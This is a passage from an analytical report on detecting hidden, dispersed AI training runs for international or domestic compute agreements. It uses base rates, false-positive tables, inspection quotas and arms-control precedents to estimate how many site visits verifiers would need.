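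However, the remaining 720,000 machines would draw about 2,400 megawatts. At 27 megawatts per EH/s, that would give Iran 88 EH/s, while Philpot estimates about 7 for mid-2025. Even if the machines were old and needed three times as much power per guess, they would produce about 29 EH/s, four times his estimate. Either the estimate of active machines is too high or many Iranian miners are counted under other countries, as Chinese miners were in 2021. If Philpot is right and the machines are modern, only about 190 megawatts were still running, and authorities had found roughly 80%. Owners could also replace seized machines during the three years of seizures, so neither percentage is a proper detection rate.

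Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution might help here. If two independent methods search the same area, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of the total:

total sites ≈ (found by method A × found by method B) ÷ found by both

Suppose meter comparisons find 3,000 mines, tips find 1,000, and 300 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 10,000 mines, of which investigators have found 3,700. No utility appears to have published the figures needed for this calculation. The calculation would also leave out any mine that could not appear on one of the lists. For example, a search for theft will never find a mine whose operator pays for its electricity.

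## How many false alarms a search would raise

The figures from Malaysia and Iran include the illegal mines that investigators found, but not the innocent premises they checked. A verifier looking for AI training sites needs both numbers, because a search that flags most hidden sites can still fail if it also flags more innocent buildings than inspectors can visit. The number of false alarms depends as much on how many innocent buildings the search screens as on how accurate the test is.

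### Overlapping distributions

Two kinds of facility can differ on average and still be hard to tell apart one at a time. Training sites probably have steadier loads than hospitals, but some hospitals are unusually steady and some training runs stop often. The two groups' load factors would therefore overlap, and a reading in the overlap could come from either group. Groups are sometimes called "statistically distinguishable" when only their averages differ, which can be shown by measuring enough buildings, but a verifier has to judge each building from its own readings.

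The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. It is the share of hidden sites that give a certain result divided by the share of innocent facilities that do. If a test flags 80% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent facilities, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged facility is a hidden site are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If 26 of 3,000 facilities are hidden sites, the odds before the test are 26 to 2,974, or about 1 to 114. With a likelihood ratio of 16, a flag raises the odds to 16 to 114, or about 1 to 7. Most flagged facilities are therefore innocent, even though the test correctly clears about 95% of innocent facilities.

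A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hidden sites. Suppose the scores of hidden sites and innocent facilities follow bell curves of equal width. A test that flags 80% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent facilities then needs the two averages to be 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the verifier raises this test's threshold until it flags only 0.1% of innocent facilities, it will flag only 27% of hidden sites. To still flag 80% of hidden sites, the verifier would need a better test, with the averages 3.9 standard deviations apart. Real scores are unlikely to follow such neat curves. A few odd factories or telephone exchanges will score very high, which makes a false positive rate of 0.1% especially hard to reach.

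### Precision in the 26-site example

Precision is the share of flagged facilities that really are hidden sites. With K hidden sites among N facilities, a sensitivity of s and a false positive rate of f, it is:

precision = Ks ÷ (Ks + (N − K)f)

For the 26-site run, we assume that N is 3,000, roughly the number of data centers worldwide between 1 and 20 megawatts, and that the test flags 80% of hidden sites (s) and 5% of innocent ones (f). It would then flag about 21 hidden sites (26 × 0.8) and 149 innocent ones (2,974 × 0.05), so its precision would be 12%. If f were 0.1%, the test would flag only three innocent sites and its precision would be 87%.

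The table repeats the calculation for populations of 1,000 and 30,000. The 1,000 is the very rough estimate for American data centers of this size, and using it assumes that the whole run is in the United States. The 30,000 is for a search that can't yet exclude factories and hospitals. The United States probably has 10,000 to 20,000 of those, so 30,000 represents a territory with somewhat more. A worldwide search of this kind might have to cover around 100,000.

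| False positive rate | N = 1,000 | N = 3,000 | N = 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 30% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 68% | 41% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 87% | 41% |

Dividing the number of candidate buildings by ten improves precision about as much as dividing the false positive rate by ten. A regulator can easily use floor areas and electricity bills to exclude factories and hospitals, which therefore improves precision as much as a much better test for training would.

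These percentages assume that a hidden run exists. If the verifier thinks there is only a 10% chance of one, the precision at N = 3,000 and f = 5% falls from 12% to about 1.4%. A government that sent inspectors to every flagged building would then be wrong about 70 times for each time it was right. This is a good reason to treat a flag as grounds for asking questions rather than as an accusation.

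### Measuring the error rates

The 80% sensitivity and the false positive rates in the table are assumptions. No published test reports both rates for real buildings of a few megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten give the sensitivity of a satellite classifier on a small sample, but not its false positive rate.

Proving a false positive rate of 0.1% would also take many tests. If a test raised no false alarms at 60 innocent buildings, the verifier could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 5%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, the verifier would have to test about 3,000 innocent buildings without a false alarm, which is about the estimated number of data centers worldwide between 1 and 20 megawatts.

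*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports both a detection rate and a false positive rate for its power-meter test, though only from simulations. In the hardest disguised case, the test detected 87% of training runs after a day. Its false positive rate was 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.44%). Waiting longer would not have helped with most of the runs it missed, because the evidence did not build up over time for 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

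Suppose a verifier used this test on the 170 flagged buildings in the example, monitoring each for a day. At the simulated rates, about 18 of the 21 hidden sites would stay on the list, along with less than one innocent site on average. Even if the real false positive rate were 10%, about 15 innocent sites would remain, and precision would still rise from 12% to 55%.

This second stage is much less useful if many of the 149 innocent sites train AI models lawfully. Even a perfect test for training would flag those sites, and a verifier would need a register of permitted training to exclude them.

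### Visits before the first find

Precision alone understates how useful the search is, because the verifier needs to find only one of the 26 sites to discover that a run exists. If inspectors visit N facilities in random order without repeats, they reach the first of K hidden sites after an average of (N + 1) ÷ (K + 1) visits. The 26 hidden sites divide the list of visits into 27 stretches of equal average length, and the first find comes at the end of the first stretch. At N = 3,000, that is 3,001 ÷ 27, or about 111 visits. If the violator had only one hidden site, inspectors would need about 1,500 visits on average. The main disadvantage of dispersal for the violator is that inspectors are likely to find the first site sooner.

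An unlucky verifier would need many more visits than the average. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a benchmark from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites: a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The table shows how many visits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one training site, again assuming a sensitivity of 80%.

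| Facilities that inspectors visit | Average visits to first find, N = 3,000 | Visits for a 90% chance, N = 3,000 | Average visits to first find, N = 30,000 | Visits for a 90% chance, N = 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any, at random | 111 | 250 | 1,111 | 2,500 |
| Flagged, f = 5% | 8 | 17 | 70 | 160 |
| Flagged, f = 1% | 2.4 | 5 | 15 | 33 |
| Flagged, f = 0.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 2.4 | 5 |

At a precision of 12%, inspectors would need only about eight visits to find the first hidden site. If a training run is spread across many sites, the verifier can also miss most of them and still detect the run. With the stricter threshold that flags 27% of hidden sites and 0.1% of innocent ones, the list at N = 3,000 would have about seven hidden sites and three innocent ones, and inspectors would usually find a hidden site on the first or second visit. The same threshold would be a bad choice for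 finding a single hidden site, because it would miss that site about three times in four.

### Sites that share a weakness

Staff, suppliers or a curious assessor might also reveal a site without an inspection. If each of the 26 sites has a 10% risk of being revealed, and these risks are independent, the chance that at least one is revealed is again 94%.

In practice, whatever protected one site would tend to protect the others. Suppose the owner is equally likely to be careful, which gives each site a 1% risk of exposure, or careless, which gives each a 19% risk. The average risk per site is still 10%, but the chance that at least one site is exposed falls to 61%. If the only possible outcomes are that all 26 sites escape or none do, that chance is only 10%.

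The same problem affects the list of flagged buildings. If a test misses one site because of how its owner built it, the test may miss all 26, and inspectors could visit 149 innocent buildings without finding anything. They would also learn less from finding nothing. Suppose the verifier starts with a 10% suspicion that a run exists. If the test's misses were independent across sites, 17 fruitless visits to flagged buildings would justify lowering that suspicion to about 1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the test cannot detect this design, the suspicion should never fall below about 2%, however many flagged buildings turn out to be innocent. Inspecting a few randomly chosen buildings as well would help a little, because a random choice doesn't depend on the test.

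Once inspectors have found one site, anything it shares with the others, such as an unusual cooling unit, an installation company or a leasing agent, could lead them to the next. A violator could make this less likely by using different suppliers and designs, but some of the designs would probably be worse than others, and more outsiders would know about the sites.

### From one site to the whole run

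Inspectors may also visit a hidden site without realising what it is for. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one part of a dispersed training run may not be able to prove that it belongs to a larger run. If inspectors recognised only half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need an average of 15 visits to identify the first one, instead of 8. Requiring owners to register AI chips would avoid most of this problem, because an unregistered cluster would itself be a violation.

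Without a registration rule, the verifier would need evidence from at least ten sites to show that the run had broken a limit of 10^26 operations. If finding one site gives no clue to the next, finding ten takes on average ten times as many visits as finding one, or about 78 visits on the flagged list at N = 3,000 and 1,111 at random. A rule about possessing chips, instead of a rule about training, would therefore cut the visits needed on the flagged list from about 78 to about 8.

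Finding one site may well give clues to the rest, as Rahman expects. Its servers have to exchange updates with other computers, and their network settings or records might show which ones. But the sites might communicate through intermediate computers, and their owner would have time to react if inspectors came to one site first.

If one site were closed, the other 25 would still have 96% of the chips and could finish the run in about 104 days instead of 100, provided that the software could continue without the missing site. Douillard and colleagues tested a training method designed for such losses by simulating frequent hardware failures. It kept 88% of its computing time productive, compared with 58% for a more conventional method that can also adjust to lost chips. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and the failures were random, so the experiment does not show how well a much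 larger run would continue if inspectors closed sites permanently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that finding the first site would stop the training. To keep the example run below 10^26 operations in 100 days, a verifier would have to close about 16 sites at the start.

### Inspection quotas

Arms control treaties allow very few inspections by these standards. The table applies New START's quota of 18 inspections a year to the example, assuming a 5% false positive rate for the flagged lists.

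| Search | Time to first find, on average | Time for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, N = 3,000 | 6 years | 14 years |
| Flagged, N = 3,000 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Random, N = 30,000 | 62 years | 140 years |
| Flagged, N = 30,000 | 4 years | 9 years |

A yearly quota of 18 visits would therefore be just enough if the verifier could limit the search to data centers, but far too small otherwise. Even with that limit, the quota allows only about five visits during the 100-day example run, and five visits to flagged data centers would have a 49% chance of finding at least one hidden site. Inspectors could still find the chips after the run ended, but the violator would already have the model.

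New START's inspections are also an imperfect precedent, because inspectors counted particular weapons, such as the warheads on deployed missiles, and did not search a country for undeclared buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer, because it lets a member that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection at short notice. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments would be reluctant to demand 17 such visits knowing that most would probably find no violation.

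The area that one inspection covers could matter as much as the quota on inspections. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would allow a single on-site inspection to cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, an area that could include most of the data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Under a similar rule, inspectors would still have to enter each building, but a violator could not rely on the quota to protect a site located among many other data centers.

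A state can also refuse a visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, or presume that the state is hiding a more serious one. This would discourage a violator from refusing every inspection of a real site. But states also refuse visits to protect military secrets, so some refusals would be false alarms.

A domestic regulator would not have these limits. Ten teams that each visited one building a day could check all 170 flagged data centers in under four weeks. If N = 30,000, there would be 1,520 flagged buildings, and visiting them all would take about seven months. The regulator would first try to clear most of those by telephone or from records.

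### Larger sites or more of them

A violator can use smaller sites, which resemble a larger number of innocent facilities, but the run then needs more sites. The next table divides the example's 130 megawatts of IT load in five ways. It counts a data center as similar if its capacity is within a factor of two of the site's metered load, and it estimates the number of similar data centers from the curve fitted to the 2023 estimates. The last column shows the risk of exposure per site that would give the whole run the same 94% risk, assuming exposures are independent.

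| IT load per site | Sites | Similar data centers worldwide | Average random visits to first find | Risk per site for a 94% risk overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MW | 130 | 2,900 | 22 | 2% |
| 2 MW | 65 | 1,800 | 27 | 4% |
| 5 MW | 26 | 920 | 34 | 10% |
| 10 MW | 13 | 570 | 41 | 19% |
| 20 MW | 7 | 350 | 44 | 32% |

Among data centers, smaller hidden sites are easier to find by random inspection. A violator that halves the size of its sites needs twice as many, but the number of similar data centers rises by a factor of only about 1.6, or 1.9 with the slope from the European register. Using smaller sites would help the violator only if the number of similar buildings more than doubled. That may happen if the verifier can't exclude other kinds of buildings, since small commercial buildings are far more numerous than large ones, but nobody has counted them by electrical load.

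Smaller sites also make the training run less efficient. If the trend Epoch AI describes continues, a violator using 1-megawatt sites would need about 190 of them, instead of 130, to train a model as good as the one trained at 26 larger sites. Random inspection would then find the first site after about 15 visits.

The violator's best reason to use small sites is that each gives off weaker signals. Suppose the test flags 80% of hidden 5-megawatt sites and 5% of similar innocent ones, but only 40% of hidden 1-megawatt sites and 10% of similar innocent ones. Inspectors visiting flagged data centers would then need about three visits to find the first 5-megawatt site and about six to find the first of 130 1-megawatt sites, so dispersal would help the violator. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below 10 megawatts, which is consistent with this, but no one has measured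 how quickly the error rates change with size.

A violator willing to wait could avoid much of this trade-off. Four 5-megawatt sites could do as much computing as 26 if they ran for 650 days instead of 100. Inspectors choosing similar data centers at random would then need about 184 visits to find the first site, compared with 34 if there were 26 sites. Rahman considers runs of up to two years plausible if an agreement slows progress elsewhere, because a model that takes that long to train would not be obsolete when it was finished. He also points out that the chance of detection adds up over time. If most of the risk comes from buying and installing the equipment, four sites with a 10% risk each have a 34% combined chance of exposure. If it comes from each day of operation, the combined chance is 94%, the same as for 26 sites, because the four run for as many site-days.
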